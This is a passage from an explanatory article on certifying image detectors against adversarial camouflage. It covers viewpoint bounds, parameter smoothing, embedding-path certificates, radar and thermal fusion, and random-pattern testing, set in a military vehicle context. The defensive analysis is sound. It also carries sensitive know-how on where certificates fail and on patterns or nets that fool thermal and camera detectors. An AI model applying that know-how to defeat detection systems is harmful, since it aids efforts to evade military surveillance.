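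The method samples this value at several angles and fits straight lines above and below the samples. The true value could still cross a line between two samples. The rate at which the value can change has a known limit, so the method calculates how far the value could cross at most and moves the line by that amount. Existing software then carries the lines through a network to check whether the label can change.

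The study used this to test a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible, and found it vulnerable to camera movement. The object's appearance stays fixed, so the certificate covers Θ, but T contains only one texture. The method also assumes that nothing moves in front of anything else as the viewpoint changes, which is reasonable for a sign but not for a tank. If the camera turns without changing its position, however, the same formula is also correct for solid objects.

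Smoothing can also work on a few parameters instead of on every pixel. TSS, a method from 2021, adds random noise to the parameters of a transformation and certifies a range of their values. Suppose a camouflage pattern has a known layout and five paints, and each colour channel of each paint may shift by 0.3. That gives 15 parameters and a total distance of √(15 × 0.3²), or about 1.2. With 10,000 noisy copies and σ = 0.5, the largest possible certified radius is 1.6, so a shift of this size would fit within it.

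The number is much better than 54 because it counts each paint once instead of counting every pixel that shows it. But the defender has to add the noise to the paints in a photograph. Software can easily vary overall brightness by brightening the whole picture. To vary one paint on a truck, it first has to find the truck and work out which pixels show that paint, and the paint may be there to prevent this. The certificate would also cover only new shades of a known layout, so it wouldn't apply if an opponent moved the stripes.

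Another approach changes the description of the object. In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) work with models that convert pictures and sentences into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and choose the label whose sentence has the embedding closest to the picture's. Two of the researchers work for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group.

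A user writes two descriptions, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". The method gradually turns the picture's embedding from the first description towards the second and calculates exactly where the label changes. In this example, the label stays "gyoza" for the first 77 percent of the way and then becomes "samosa". The user doesn't need to collect pictures of triangular gyoza.

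One could write "a tank in woodland camouflage" as the second description and get a certificate within seconds. But the certificate would cover only one path through the embeddings, and a real camouflaged tank's embedding may not be on it. An attacker who computes a pattern against the model would try to push the embedding off that path.

Earlier methods, including GCERT (2023), certify paths through the settings of an image generator, which can represent changes such as weather. Each point on a path at least produces a picture. Yang and colleagues point out that the generator needs a lot of training data for every kind of change. For camouflage, the certificate would cover only the patterns along the chosen path, and an opponent has no reason to use one of them.

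### A second sensor that the pattern doesn't affect

The most direct way to limit the attacker is to use a sensor that can't detect the pattern. Let z be the reading from a radar or thermal camera. We assume that the pattern does not change z for any texture in T under any condition in Θ. The attacker may still change the ordinary camera's image in any way.

Under this assumption, a certificate is easy to get. Suppose the radar alone finds 70 percent of vehicles, and the system reports a vehicle whenever either the camera or the radar finds one. The system's certified recall is then at least 70 percent, whatever the paint, because the radar's detections don't depend on it. If the system instead reports a vehicle only when both sensors find one, there is no certificate, because paint that hides a vehicle from the camera also hides it from the system.

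Under the first rule, the system also raises every false alarm from either sensor. Its certified performance comes entirely from the radar, although the camera may help with unpainted vehicles or badly designed patterns.

Many systems instead feed both sensors into one network that learns how much to rely on each, which is less transparent than either rule. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that such systems were highly sensitive to attacks on the camera, while the radar attacks it tested had comparatively little effect. An unaffected radar is therefore not enough, because the network also has to use it when the camera is wrong. The paper recommends estimating each sensor's reliability separately, checking whether the sensors agree, and relying on one alone when necessary, but it provides no certificates for these designs.

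Some researchers have proved guarantees for combined sensors. *MMCert* (2024), which claims to be the first certified defense for models with several kinds of input, runs the model on many small random samples of those inputs and combines the answers. Its experiments covered finding roads and recognising emotions. As with masks, leaving out all the paint removes the whole vehicle from the camera image, so any guarantee about a fully painted vehicle would have to come from the other sensor.

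*COMMIT* (2024) certifies detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. It adds different amounts of noise to the two sensors and calculates lower bounds for object detection and for how well the box fits. It reports a gain of 53.23 percent in certified robustness to rotation over single-sensor models. This shows that large detectors with two sensors can be certified, but rotating a car is very different from repainting it.

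The assumption about z may be false for military vehicles. Some nets and covers reduce a vehicle's heat and radar signatures as well as changing its appearance. The Fraunhofer study of palettes cites work in which the patterns on clothing made with aerogel, an insulating material, fooled thermal detectors even while the wearer was moving. Ordinary paint can also change a thermal image, because a dark hull warms up more in the sun than a pale one.

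A defender could replace the exact assumption with a weaker one, such as a limit on how far a cover can lower the apparent temperature. The proof would then have to show that the thermal detector still works under every allowed reduction. An engineer could measure this limit on a real net, unlike a limit on pixels, but would have to repeat the measurement whenever the opponent bought a better net.

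### Training on camouflage and testing at random

Training on generated camouflage is the most practical of these options today, and it raised a detector's score in the tests by Stein and colleagues. But it doesn't define a set T that the detector is guaranteed to handle.

The same is true of training against computed attacks. Chiang and colleagues left this training out of their comparison because it gives no guarantee, although it produces some of the most robust models in tests. They cite a stronger attack that found 47 percent more successful examples than the usual attack against the same models.

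Testing random patterns can give a defender a statistical guarantee, but it doesn't cover an opponent who chooses the pattern deliberately. If a detector finds the vehicle under all of 3,000 patterns drawn at random from T, the defender can be 95 percent confident that the detector fails on fewer than 0.1 percent of such patterns. In the Fraunhofer study, random patterns in one palette left a detector's AP at 0.89 when people appeared on new backgrounds, while optimised patterns with the same colours and number of cells reduced it to 0.38.
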